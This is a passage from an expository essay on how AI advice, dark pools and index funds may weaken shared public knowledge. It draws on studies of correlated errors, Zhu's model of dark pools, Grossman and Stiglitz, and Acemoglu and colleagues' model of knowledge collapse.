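The Q-statistic measures how much two judges' errors overlap. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when, for instance, both are always right or wrong together. Suppose two judges each get 60 of 100 headlines right. If they are both right on 36, both wrong on 16 and split on the other 48, Q is 0. If they are both right on 50, both wrong on 30 and split on only 20, Q is about 0.88. In the study, Q averaged 0.855 for pairs of models, 0.387 for pairs of people and 0.548 in mixed crowds.

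Individual people were right 55% of the time, and averaging the answers of eight raised this to 61.1%. Individual models were more accurate, at 61%, but averaging helped them less, raising accuracy to 65.2%. Mixing people with randomly chosen models gave 64.1%, slightly worse than models alone. When Abels and Lenaerts instead chose models that scored well on a standard test, the mixed crowd reached 67.8%, compared with 65.4% for a crowd of only such models. When they also used headlines with known answers to learn whom to trust on each subject, the mixed crowd reached 81.3%.

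The people in these crowds never saw the models' answers, so the models did not influence their mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also favours combining human and AI judgements made separately. The figures come from a single set of headlines and might have been quite different if the people had asked a model first.

### When several AIs advise one person

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people in Japan to make one of three kinds of prediction: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. Each person judged 50 cases, first alone and then again after seeing advice from one, three or five AIs. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

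People's first answers were right 64% of the time. On the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. Three advisers also beat one on the dating task, but not clearly on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the advisers strongly influenced people's answers, even when the advisers were wrong. On the income task, people whose first answer was correct kept it 60% of the time when one adviser in a panel of three AIs agreed with them, but only 21% of the time when all three disagreed. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. People were also more willing to abandon a wrong answer when the panel was unanimous, so following it often helped. In panels of five, a single dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority on the reoffending and dating tasks, while a three-to-two split left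 accuracy no better than before the advice.

Agreement among advisers is much less trustworthy when they share mistakes, as with the voters who all copied one assistant. Sasahara and colleagues point out that the person asking can't tell from the votes alone whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong.

Tsuchiya and Baba scored each person's answers but did not combine them into a group answer. They also drew each person's advisers at random from a pool of at least 30. If they had given everyone the same advisers, the people who gave up correct answers would have done so on the same cases, and a majority vote could not have corrected those errors.

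### What separates harm from no harm

Whether AI advice makes a group more accurate depends largely on whether the AI's mistakes are worse than the ones its members already share. The trainees in the cancer study kept misreading the same scans, so an AI that was right on most scans made their committees more accurate. The Metaculus crowd was already far more accurate than the models, so it would have risked a much larger loss of accuracy by deferring to them.

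Accuracy also depends on whether people keep using their own evidence. Trainees who could check the AI's verdict against the scan rejected most of its errors, but people facing a unanimous panel often gave up correct answers. The risk is greatest when a large group relies on one source, or on several that tend to be wrong at the same time.

All of these studies used questions with known answers, and the experiments with human participants used brief tasks. The researchers supplied the scans and profiles that people judged. Participants did not have to decide whether to look for new evidence or publish what they had learned, so the experiments could not detect a group becoming less informed because its members had stopped doing either.

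## What happens to public prices when private venues take the easy trades?

Economists have studied a similar shift in stock markets for decades. A public exchange combines what many traders know into a price that anyone can see. Many trades now happen on private venues, which use this price but add little information to it. Customers who trade privately often get a better deal, much as Mara does from her assistant. Whether the public price gets worse depends on which traders leave the exchange.

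### How trades carry information into prices

Price discovery is the process by which trading brings scattered information into a public price. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published a model of this process in 1985, and Albert Kyle published another the same year. Both models distinguish informed traders, who know something about an asset's value, from uninformed traders, who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash.

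In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a dealer called a market maker quotes a bid, the price at which she will buy, and a higher ask, the price at which she will sell. The gap between them is the spread. Suppose an announcement tomorrow will show that a share is worth either $90 or $110, and today the two values are equally likely. Of every 100 orders, 20 come from informed traders, who already know the value, and 80 come from uninformed traders, who are as likely to buy as to sell. If the share is worth $110, about 60 of the 100 orders will be to buy, made up of all the informed orders and half of the rest. If it is worth $90, only about 40 will be. A buy order therefore raises the chance of $110 from 50% to 60%, and the share's expected value from $100 to $102. The market maker must ask at least $102 to avoid losing money on average. By the same reasoning, she bids $98.

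The $4 spread protects her against adverse selection, which here means that informed people trade with her only when her price is wrong in their favour. Her caution also brings information into the price. With no other news, she values the share at $102 after one buy order and at about $103.85 after a second in a row.

Kyle's model describes the same problem from the informed trader's side. An informed trader hides orders among those of uninformed traders, and the market maker sets the price from the total order flow, which is the buy and sell orders that reach her (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). In both models, the uninformed traders lose money on average, and their losses fund the informed traders' profits.

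### Where the private trades go

Exchanges are lit venues, which show orders publicly before they trade, while dark pools keep them hidden. In a typical dark pool, customers submit orders without naming a price, and the pool matches buyers with sellers at the midpoint between the exchange's bid and ask. In the example, they would trade at $100, so each would do $2 better than on the exchange. But a buyer can't buy there if the pool has no seller for her.

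Internalisation is another private route, in which a broker or wholesaler fills a customer's order itself. US brokers such as Robinhood send small investors' orders to wholesalers such as Citadel, which pay for them. According to Ernst and Spatt's *Payment for Order Flow And Asset Choice* (2022), small investors are less likely than other traders to know something the wholesaler doesn't, so the exchange's spread is wider than it needs to be for them. A wholesaler can offer them a slightly better price than the exchange, pay the broker and still make a profit. Ernst and Spatt estimate that small investors in US shares gained $20 million to $30 million a month from these better prices between January 2019 and October 2021. Customers who traded options, however, got worse prices from the market makers who paid their brokers.

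About half of US share trading now takes place off exchanges. The proportion rose by 3.61 percentage points in 2025 to 50.6%, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). The trading firm Virtu (2026) put it at 46.5% in March 2026. Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026) put it at 50.1% in July, and Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026) reports a further rise of 0.39 points in August. Dark pools handled 17.74% of US trading in 2025, according to Rosenblatt's *Let There Be Light*. Other off-exchange trading includes wholesalers' trades with small investors and trades that brokers arrange by hand.

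### Fewer random orders, a clearer signal

Suppose the share in the example is worth $110, so all 20 informed orders are to buy. The 80 random orders mostly cancel out, but they typically leave an imbalance of about √80, or 8.9 orders. The market maker can't tell informed orders from random ones. Her signal-to-noise ratio is 20/√80 ≈ 2.2, so the informed orders are a little over twice the typical random imbalance. About 1% of the time, the random orders include so many sells that sells outnumber buys overall, which wrongly signals a low value.

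If 60 of the random orders move to a dark pool, the typical imbalance among the remaining 20 is √20, or about 4.5 orders, and the ratio doubles to about 4.5. Even if all 20 sold, they would only balance the informed buyers, and the chance of that is about one in a million. The exchange has lost most of its customers, but its order flow is a much better guide to the share's value.

However, trading on the public exchange has become more expensive. Informed traders now place half of the orders instead of a fifth, so the market maker raises her ask to $105 and lowers her bid to $95. An informed buyer who used to make $8 a share now makes $5. Some informed traders may decide that research no longer pays. If informed orders fall from 20 to 10, the ratio is 10/√20 ≈ 2.2, and the whole gain is gone. If they fall further, the order flow becomes less informative than before the dark pool opened.

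### Zhu's case for dark pools

Zhu (2014), in *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?*, modelled traders who choose between an exchange and a dark pool. An asset's value becomes public after the first of two trading periods, so informed traders have to act in the first. Uninformed traders can wait, though waiting costs some of them more than others. The argument runs as follows:

1. A dark pool cannot guarantee a trade, because it has no market maker to take surplus orders. If buyers outnumber sellers, it chooses at random which buyers to match.
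2. Informed traders all want the same side. Suppose that a pool has 30 uninformed buyers and 30 uninformed sellers, and that 20 informed buyers join them. There are now 30 sellers for 50 buyers, so each buyer has a 60% chance of trading.
3. Uninformed buyers have the same 60% chance when the news is good. When it is bad, the informed traders are sellers, and every buyer finds a match. An uninformed buyer therefore trades 80% of the time on average, while an informed one always faces the 60% chance.
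4. The pool therefore suits uninformed traders better, and relatively more of them leave the exchange. The orders that remain there reveal more about the asset's value.

Uninformed traders have better odds of trading in the pool, but they are most likely to buy just before the price falls. Informed traders stay out of the pool when the asset's value can't change much, but larger possible changes widen the exchange's spread enough to drive some of them in. Under conditions that Zhu considers natural, the pool still attracts a larger proportion of uninformed traders than of informed ones.

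Zhu also lets traders decide whether to pay for information. When little is at stake, opening a dark pool always reduces the number who do, yet the exchange's price still becomes more informative. The share worth $90 or $110 helps to show why. The ask exceeds the $100 midpoint by $10 times the fraction of orders that come from informed traders. Before the dark pool opened, that fraction was a fifth, so the ask was $102, research earned $8, and 20 traders found it worthwhile. If fewer than 20 do now, research must be earning less than $8. The ask must then be above $102, which means that informed traders place more than a fifth of the exchange's orders even though there are fewer of them.

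That protects the price only because of how Zhu treats noise. In the earlier example, each random order was independent of the others, so removing three-quarters of them only halved the noise. Zhu assumes that the exchange keeps a fixed fraction of the imbalance among all uninformed traders, so if three-quarters of them leave, three-quarters of the noise goes too. The signal-to-noise ratio would then quadruple, and it would still be double its original level if half of the informed traders gave up. With independent orders, the signal from 10 informed traders among 30 is no clearer than the signal from 20 among 100, even though the 10 make up a larger share.

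In Zhu's numerical illustration, when much is at stake, the dark pool reduces the typical pricing error from 7.1% to 2.6% of the amount by which the value can rise or fall. The pool improves prices on average, but in rare cases a great many uninformed traders happen to sell just as good news is coming. The market maker then misreads the order flow with more confidence than without the pool, and the price ends up further from the truth. Zhu also constructs a case in which the pool makes prices less accurate on average. Some uninformed traders are stuck on the exchange and the rest stay off it, so only informed traders move when the pool opens.

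### The assumption that divides Zhu and Ye

Mao Ye's *A Glimpse into the Dark* (2011) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a dark pool makes the exchange's price less informative, especially for shares whose value is very uncertain. Zhu attributes the disagreement to Ye's assumption that only informed traders choose where to trade, whereas in Zhu's model uninformed traders choose too. If the 80 random orders must stay on the exchange and 10 of the 20 informed orders move to the pool, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.1.

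Ye's model also has only one informed trader. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2015), in *Dark trading and price discovery*, point out that such a trader has no rivals crowding the same side of the dark pool. He can also trade less aggressively on the exchange to make more money in the pool. With many competing informed traders, as in Zhu's model, anyone who held back would leave the profit to others.

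Activist investors are a good real-world example of traders with unique information. They buy a large stake in a company to change how it is run, and nobody else knows their plans until they announce them. In *Strategic Informed Trading and Dark Pools*, Mao Ye and Wei Zhu (2018) studied trades that activists later disclosed to the US regulator. A one-standard-deviation increase in the value of an activist's information raised the dark pool's market share by 5.8% and reduced price discovery by 9.7%.

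In a third model, from Linlin Ye's *Understanding the Impacts of Dark Pools on Price Discovery* (2016), everyone can choose a venue, but the informed traders' evidence is unreliable. Those with strong evidence go to the exchange, where they are sure to trade. Those with moderate evidence prefer the pool, since its better price reduces their loss if they are wrong, and those with weak evidence don't trade. A dark pool therefore improves the exchange's price when most informed traders have precise information and worsens it when they don't. The model reproduces Zhu's result when information is perfect, and Mao Ye's when uninformed traders cannot choose where to trade.

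### Dark trading in Australian shares

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš tested these predictions on the 500 largest companies listed on the Australian Securities Exchange, from February 2008 to October 2011. The exchange was the country's only one at the time, and brokers had to report dark trades to it immediately, so they could be identified precisely. The study separately counted block trades, which are very large trades, generally worth at least A$1 million, that brokers negotiate privately.

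The researchers judged the quality of prices by how predictable their movements were. If a share's price already reflects the available information, recent moves in the share or the wider market shouldn't help anyone forecast that price's next move.

Traders sorted themselves much as Zhu predicted. On average, weighted by trading volume, A$10,000 of dark trading permanently moved the price by 0.0041%, while the same amount of trading on the exchange moved it by 0.0065%. This suggests that dark trades carried less information. Spreads on the exchange also widened by an estimated 11% as dark trading rose from zero to 10% of a share's dollar volume.

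Relating dark trading to price quality was harder, because traders may go to dark pools on days when the exchange is already working badly. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that change the amount of dark trading but should not affect price quality in any other way. They tried two sets:

- The first came from changes in the market. In November 2009, the exchange dropped a rule that had made brokers display an order for ten seconds before trading it in the dark. In mid-2010, it changed its fees and opened its own dark pool. The number of brokers' dark pools also grew from four to 16 over the period.
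- The second was the average level of dark trading on the same day in other companies of similar size.

With both sets, more dark trading made prices less efficient, and the estimated effects tended to be larger than in a simple comparison. The market changes affected every company at once, so other events in the same months could have contributed, though the researchers allowed for a general trend over time. The other set relies on similar companies, which often respond to the same news, and the researchers allowed for the price efficiency of those companies.

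Dark trading began to harm price efficiency when it exceeded about 10% of a share's dollar volume on a given day. Below that level it was harmless and possibly helpful. An increase from 10% to 20% worsened the measures of price efficiency by 10% to 15% of a standard deviation in the simple comparison, and by 19% to 26% with the instrumental variables. Block trades did no overall harm until they reached about 40% of volume, perhaps because brokers found buyers and sellers who would not otherwise have traded.

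Zhu's model can explain the wider spreads but not the less efficient prices. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš suggest that this may be because the model assumes all informed traders know the same thing. Under that assumption, if half of them stop doing research, the other half still bring all the information to the market. But if each trader would have discovered something different, the market loses whatever those who stopped would have found.

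*Aggregate Market Quality Implications of Dark Trading* (Aquilina, Diaz-Rainey and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in the London market. The study examined 288 large companies from 2010 to 2015 and found no overall harm at the levels of dark trading then present. It estimated that harm might begin once dark trading reaches 11% to 17% of a share's trading, depending on the measure. The upper end is uncertain because dark trading exceeded 15% in only about 1.7% of the observations.

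About half of all US trading is off-exchange, but these thresholds don't imply that this is harming US prices. The Australian figure applies to one company's stock on one day and leaves out block trades. Market-wide totals tend to be higher than the level for a typical stock, because dark trading is heaviest in the most traded stocks. In Australia, small investors' orders also went almost entirely to the exchange, while US brokers send most such orders to wholesalers.

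### A market in the laboratory

In *How Dark Trading Harms Financial Markets?*, Halim, Riyanto and colleagues compared otherwise identical experimental markets with and without a dark pool. The experiment had 192 students in Singapore, in 16 sessions of 12. The students traded an asset whose payout depended on which of two virtual urns a computer had picked. In some sessions, they could trade only on an exchange with public orders. In others, they could also use a dark pool that matched orders at the exchange's midpoint. After six rounds in which nobody knew the urn, the researchers told either three or nine of the 12 traders which one had been picked.

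With three informed traders, the dark pool made prices less accurate, increasing their distance from the correct price by 6 to 12 percentage points. The smaller estimate accounts for differences between participants, such as their attitude to risk. With nine informed traders, the dark pool had no clear effect on accuracy. Total trading stayed about the same in both cases, but much of it moved off the exchange. When few traders knew the correct price, the others had to learn it from public orders, and the dark pool reduced the number of those orders.

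Zhu's sorting did not appear in this experiment. The dark pool attracted informed traders more than uninformed ones, perhaps because three informed traders in a market of 12 don't crowd one side of it much. All the informed traders knew the same thing, so the loss of accuracy with three of them can't have come from losing information that only one trader had. Since they received the information free, the experiment couldn't show whether dark trading discourages research. Halim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a dark pool encouraged traders to buy information, provided that the information was reliable enough.

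Dark trading can affect traders' gains and price accuracy differently. With many informed traders, it left prices about as accurate as before, but the asset less reliably reached the people who valued it most. Aldridge, however, reports a simulation in which 20,000 traders were 17% better off in total in a dark pool than on a lit exchange. That figure doesn't measure how much outsiders could learn from the price.

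### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like a dark pool, an AI assistant takes customers from a public venue it depends on. The pool uses the exchange's prices, and the assistant learned from public questions and answers. Both also take many of the routine cases. If Zhu's result applied to public forums, the questions left there would be harder on average, and experts could find the interesting ones more easily.

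But Zhu's informed traders stay on the exchange because they can't count on a match in the dark pool. Linlin Ye cites two studies in which dark pools filled only about 2% to 4% of orders. An assistant doesn't need a counterparty, so if forty programmers ask it about the same date problem in one morning, it can answer all of them and none has to try the forum. People have a reason to take a hard question to the forum when the assistant fails to answer it, which should happen less often as models improve.

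A wholesaler is a closer match, because it fills orders itself. But it loses money when it trades with people who know more than it does, so it seeks out uninformed traders and prefers to leave the rest to the exchange. An AI company has no similar reason to avoid experts. A specialist who explains a mistake in a chat may even give the company useful training data for its next model.

Dark pools conceal orders before a trade, but US and Australian rules require a public report afterward. Zhu finds that publishing the volume of dark trading makes the closing price on the exchange even more informative. Nobody has to publish a comparable record of what people ask an assistant, or even a count of their questions.

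The market models are a poor guide to the value of routine questions. A random order contains no information about a share's value and makes the price less accurate. But even a beginner's question can reveal a common problem or prompt an answer that others look up later.

Informed traders and programmers also have different reasons to reveal what they know. An informed trader profits only by trading, and trading on the exchange moves the price, so the information comes out even if the trader would rather keep it secret. A programmer who has solved a problem can use the solution without sharing it, and she may not bother to post it even if many people on the forum need it.

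## Who gathers information when a convenient service gives it away?

Anyone can look up a share price for free and benefit from research that took analysts months. People who use an AI assistant benefit in the same way from answers that programmers once wrote on forums. But if every investor relied on the price alone, nobody would do the research behind it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) works out how much research investors would actually do.

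### Why a price can't reveal everything

Some economists held that prices fully reflect all available information. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that this is impossible if information costs money:

1. Investors have to pay for research, but they can see the price for free.
2. When those who have done research trade, they push the price towards what they know.
3. If nothing else moved the price, other investors could work out the researchers' findings from the price alone.
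4. Each researcher would then do just as well by reading the price, and would save the cost of research. All of them would reason this way, so nobody would do any.
5. The price would then reveal nothing, and a single investor who paid for research could beat everyone else. So a market without research can't last either.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, noise preserves the incentive to gather information. The number of shares on offer varies at random, so investors who see only a high price can't tell whether it reflects good news or a shortage of shares. Researchers therefore keep part of their advantage, and the profit from it pays for their research.

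### How much has to stay hidden

In the model, a share pays u = θ + ε. Research reveals θ, while nobody can know ε in advance. Investors can pay c to learn θ, or infer what they can from the price P. The market settles when the two choices are equally attractive:

e^(ac) × √[Var(u|θ) / Var(u|P)] = 1

Here a is investors' aversion to risk. Var(u|θ) is the uncertainty about the payoff that remains for someone who knows θ, and Var(u|P) is what remains for someone who knows only the price. The condition can be rearranged as:

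1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the price and θ, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. The left-hand side is the proportion of the variation in θ that nobody can infer from the price.

Suppose that research costs $500 and removes half the uncertainty about the payoff, so n = 1. Let a be 0.0001 per dollar, which describes someone who would pay about $50 to avoid winning or losing $1,000 on a coin toss. Then 10.5% of the researchers' information must stay out of the price. This share rises to 22.1% if research costs $1,000, and to 100% at about $3,470, when nobody does research.

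Now suppose some researchers give up and the hidden proportion rises from 10.5% to 20%. The rise makes research that costs $500 worth about $910 to an investor, so others take it up until the hidden proportion falls back to 10.5%.

The second equation doesn't include the amount of noise. If the random swings in supply halve in size, half of the researchers stop, and the price stays exactly as informative. A fall in the number of researchers therefore doesn't prove that prices have become less informative. The equilibrium amount of research also isn't necessarily the right amount for society, a question Grossman and Stiglitz left open.

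### A test with index funds

An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large US companies, without researching any of them. It can be very cheap because it relies on prices that other investors' research helped to set. *On Index Investing* (Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg, 2022) mentions one that charges 0.03% a year.

*Is passive investment inflating a stockmarket bubble?* (2026) reports an industry estimate that as much as 60% of the money in American share funds is in passive funds. The economist Marco Sammon put these funds' share of the whole stock market lower, at about 16%, in an interview for Rational Reminder's *How are Passive Investors Affecting the Stock Market?* He said the share is at least a third if it includes pension funds and others that copy an index themselves.

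Coles and colleagues tested how index funds affect research and prices using two lists, the Russell 1000 of the largest US companies and the Russell 2000 of the next largest. Companies near the boundary may switch lists each June. For the switches of 2007 to 2016, the researchers compared companies that only just switched with similar ones that only just stayed, from a year before to a year after. This difference-in-differences design estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, less affected one.

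When a company dropped into the Russell 2000, index funds' stake in it rose by an average of 2.1 percentage points, from about 10% of its market value. Research on the company appeared to fall, with views of its official filings down about 22%, from 205 a day to 159, and analysts' reports down about 10%. These estimates were imprecise, but the changes were clearer for companies that moved up out of the index, whose filing views rose by about 23% and analysts' reports by 15%.

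Prices did not become detectably less accurate. Coles and colleagues tested whether price movements departed from a random walk, whether shares were mispriced according to 11 known patterns, and whether prices kept drifting after companies announced their earnings. None of these measures changed significantly. The researchers caution that switching lists may have other effects, for example on analysts who follow only one of them.

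*Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness* (Sammon, 2025) reports the less comforting finding that the growth of passive ownership over 30 years reduced the information in prices ahead of earnings announcements by about a quarter of its average level, or a sixth of a standard deviation. In 2022 slides on this research, Sammon illustrated one of the measures with a share that rises 5% in total over the weeks before a company announces good results and the day of the announcement. Investors had anticipated most of the news if 4 points of the rise came before that day, but little of it if only 1 point did.

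Those slides also describe two tests, one using companies added to the S&P 500 and the other using companies that switched between Russell indexes. Both found that passive ownership made prices less informative. Across US companies generally, 15 percentage points more passive ownership was associated with about 1.7 fewer analyst forecasts per company, compared with an average of 8.6.

### Why the results conflict

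Both studies used Russell switches, so the setting can't explain their disagreement. They differ in when they looked for information in the price. Sammon recalls a college friend whose employer paid him to drive around rural Massachusetts counting the motorhomes at dealerships, so that it could predict sales before the manufacturer reported them. If nobody counts the motorhomes, the price is less accurate for a few weeks, until the manufacturer publishes its results, everyone reads them for free, and the price adjusts. Sammon's measure would show the lost accuracy, but a test of whether prices drift after the announcement would not.

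Sammon adds that index funds may even help prices absorb news once it is public. They lend their shares to investors who want to bet that the price will fall, which makes it easier to trade on bad news.

The effect may also have been too small for Coles and colleagues to detect. Their tests could reliably detect changes of between a sixth and a third of a standard deviation, after passive ownership had risen by about two percentage points. Sammon estimates that three decades of growth in passive ownership, treated as roughly 15 points in the slides, produced a change of a sixth of a standard deviation. If the effect is proportional, a two-point rise would produce a change of about a fortieth of a standard deviation.

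Other research is divided too. Morck and Yavuz, in *Indexing and the Incorporation of Exogenous Information Shocks to Stock Prices*, found that shares of currency-sensitive companies reacted less to exchange-rate changes while in an index than while outside it. Buss and Sundaresan, in *More Risk, More Information*, give a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. In their model, passive ownership makes it cheaper for companies to raise money, so they take on riskier projects, which gives active investors more reason to research them.

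### Fewer researchers, working harder

Prices can stay as accurate when fewer people do research, because those who remain can do more. In a laboratory market, however, Corgnet, DeSantis and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Passive Investing Effect the Informational Efficiency of Prices?*, found that adding index trackers made prices less accurate and active traders better off, especially those with private information. Such higher profits should draw people back into research.

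*How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2025) estimates how strongly large US investors respond when others become passive. It measures how much more of a stock investors buy when its price falls, which is a way of correcting a price that is too low. Active investing fell by 32% over 20 years, and the market's sensitivity to prices would have fallen by the same amount if the remaining investors had not responded. The paper estimates that it fell by 11%, because those investors traded more aggressively and made up for two-thirds of the loss. They may not make up for all of it because finding new trades can require new research, and many fund managers have contracts that limit what they can buy.

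This makes the number of passive investors a poor guide to the quality of prices. In *How much passive investing is too much?*, Powell reports on the argument, from an essay in the *Financial Analysts Journal*, that prices carry useful information at any level of passive ownership below 100%.

Trading profits may not pay for most research. Kadan and Manela (2026), in *The Value of Information*, estimated that informed investors in US shares earn about 0.04% of the market's value a year. They based this on how far prices move against uninformed traders when those traders place orders. Between 2003 and 2024, investors paid active fund managers about 0.50% a year, more than 12 times as much. Some of those fees may pay for other services. But if investors have been overpaying for research, their fees may have kept prices more accurate than trading profits alone would have, and a move to index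 funds would take away some of that money.

### Do volunteers have the same reason to return?

A trader earns more from being right when other people are wrong, while a person who answers forum questions gets reputation points and thanks, which depend on how many people read the answer.

Suppose that one reader in 50 votes for a good answer. If 1,000 people read it, its author gets 20 votes. If 900 of them ask an AI assistant instead, the author gets two votes for the same half-hour of work. The assistant may have learned the solution from the author's page, in which case the answer still helps all 1,000 people, but the 900 who asked the assistant won't vote for it.

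When some researchers leave a market, those who stay can earn more, but a forum's remaining contributors get less recognition when readers leave. If those contributors stop answering, more readers have a reason to go. But contributors who stay have fewer rivals for each vote, and some people answer mainly because they enjoy hard problems. Many will also keep solving problems that come up in their own work, though they may not publish the solutions.

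Readers might also come back if the assistant started giving bad answers, but they would have to notice first. Mara would return to the forum if her dates were still wrong, but probably not if her repaired program had a security hole. In a market, a trader can profit from an error that nobody else has noticed, so the market can correct it even if the people who are mistaken never find out.

Experts who charge for their work are closer to traders, because a consultant can raise her prices if free answers become scarce. An AI company that loses customers when its assistant gives poor answers also has a reason to pay specialists for the missing information. These payments keep people gathering information, but whoever pays usually decides whether anyone else can see what they find.

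Prediction markets pay people for information and make the resulting price public. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and currently costs 40 cents. Someone whose research suggests a 60% chance can expect to make 20 cents on each contract, and would make more if the price were further from the truth. Their buying raises the price, which everybody can see.

Grossman and Stiglitz's problem still applies, because somebody has to lose the money that the researchers make. A sponsor can cover those losses if it wants the forecast enough. A prediction market also needs a question that will have a clear answer by a known date. Its price gives the odds without the reasons. If traders bet on whether the next version of Mara's software library will fix the date problem, she could learn the odds of a fix from the price, but not which setting to change.

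## Can more accurate AI advice leave a community knowing less?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people have less reason to learn when those before them have learned less. In this model, an AI that gives everyone better advice can start a decline in learning, and under some conditions the decline continues until the community knows nothing useful. Learning in a community may therefore differ from stock market research, which becomes more profitable when fewer people do it, drawing some people back.

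### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

The model separates general knowledge, which is useful to a whole community, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's case. A doctor needs to know both how a disease works and what is happening in her patient. If Mara had traced her date problem herself, she would have learned which format her customers' files use and discovered something useful to other programmers about the library.

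In each period of the model, a new group of people each try to estimate two numbers. One describes the general state of the world and is the same for everybody, and the other describes the person's own case. An estimate succeeds if it is within one unit of the truth. In the simplest version, a person's payoff is:

P(X) × P(Y) − e^α/α

Here X is the precision of general knowledge, Y is the precision of what the person knows about their own case, and P is the chance that an estimate with that precision succeeds. The last term is the cost of effort, e. Three assumptions do most of the work:

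- Effort tells a person about their own case and also adds a little to a public pool of general knowledge. The community is so large that nobody notices the effect of their own addition, so people choose their effort only for what it tells them about their own case.
- The AI gives each person evidence about their own case, which increases Y. In the basic version, it adds nothing to general knowledge.
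- The two chances are multiplied, so solving one's own case is worthless without general knowledge.

People put less effort into learning when AI is more accurate, because the AI has already given them most of what they wanted from that effort. They put in more effort when there is more general knowledge, because understanding their own case is then useful more often.

### How general knowledge goes out of date

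A community has to keep renewing its general knowledge because the world changes. New diseases appear, and software libraries change their defaults. The model describes this with one equation:

X′ = 1/(Σ² + 1/(X + λIe))

X′ is the precision of general knowledge in the next period. I is the size of the community that pools what it learns, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds, so λIe is the community's total contribution. Σ² is the variance that a period of change adds.

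Suppose that Σ² is 0.1, and that general knowledge and the contribution are both 5:

1. The contribution raises precision from 5 to 10.
2. A precision of 10 means an error variance of 0.1.
3. Change in the world adds another 0.1, which makes 0.2.
4. A variance of 0.2 is a precision of 5, so knowledge is back where it started.

If an AI leads people to halve their contribution, precision falls to 4.3 in the next period, then to 4.0, and settles near 3.9. This is a mild loss, with general estimates succeeding 95% of the time instead of 97%.

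However, this calculation keeps effort fixed at half its old level. With less general knowledge, people have slightly less reason to make an effort, so they reduce it again, and knowledge falls further. Whether this feedback dies away depends on how much people cut their effort when knowledge falls.

### Gradual decline or a tipping point

The elasticity of effort measures how strongly effort responds to its return. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% fall in the return reduces effort by about 2%. In the model, the elasticity equals 1/(α − 1), and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on whether it is above or below 4.

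We can see where the 4 comes from by imagining a community that already knows very little, and whose general knowledge then falls to a quarter of its current level.

- The chance of a successful general estimate is roughly proportional to √X at these low levels, so it halves. The return to effort halves too.
- The contribution that would keep knowledge steady is roughly Σ²X², so it falls to a sixteenth.
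- If the elasticity is 4, people cut their effort to (1/2)⁴, or a sixteenth, which is just enough. If it is 3, they cut it only to an eighth, and knowledge recovers. If it is 5, they cut it to a thirty-second, and knowledge keeps falling.

If the elasticity is below 4, a more accurate AI lowers general knowledge but never eliminates it. If it is above 4, a community's knowledge can remain stable at a high level, but it collapses if it falls below a tipping point. Greater AI accuracy lowers the stable level and raises the tipping point until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, knowledge collapses whatever its starting level.

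The table extends the example. The first column shows how much effort people would give up because of the AI if general knowledge stayed at 5. The other columns show where general knowledge settles once people have also responded to its decline. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that people's own effort contributes only a small part of what they know about their own case.

| Initial cut in effort | General knowledge, elasticity of 2 | General knowledge, elasticity of 6 |
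|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 75% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 82% | 2.4 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 6, an 80% cut reduces the success rate of general estimates from 97% to 77%, and an 82% cut eventually reduces it to zero. The tipping point also rises, from about 0.07 without the AI to about 0.7 with the 80% cut, so a much smaller shock could endanger a community that was safe before. Because the model's periods have no set length, we can't tell whether a collapse would take five years or fifty.

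The threshold of 4 depends on how the model scores estimates and how a person's effort affects their public contribution. In one extension, the contribution from effort e is proportional to e^β, and the threshold becomes 4/β. The threshold falls to 2 if β is 2, so that doubling effort quadruples the contribution, and rises to 8 if β is 1/2.

### Why better advice can help at first and harm later

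A fall in general knowledge doesn't necessarily leave people worse off, since they also get better advice. The next table shows both effects at an elasticity of 2, where there is no tipping point. People start with a precision of 0.5 on their own case, and the table leaves out the small cost of effort.

| Precision of the AI | Success on own case | Success on both, at first | General knowledge, eventually | Success on both, eventually |
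|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 51% | 5.0 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 67% | 3.1 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 84% | 82% | 1.2 | 60% |
| 3.5 | 95% | 93% | 0.1 | 26% |

The most accurate AI gives its first users the best results and later generations the worst. Relying on it is still reasonable for each person, because someone who gets advice that is right 95% of the time gains almost nothing by studying their own case. People in this example therefore immediately cut their effort by more than 99%.

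Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare peaks at a single level of AI accuracy, provided that people know at least a modest amount about their own case without effort or AI. That level may be zero, in which case any AI advice does harm in the long run. As accuracy increases, further improvements in advice matter less because the advice is already good, while further losses of general knowledge matter more because little is left. Even with an elasticity below 4, welfare approaches zero as the AI becomes perfectly accurate.

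### Wider pooling and deliberately vaguer advice

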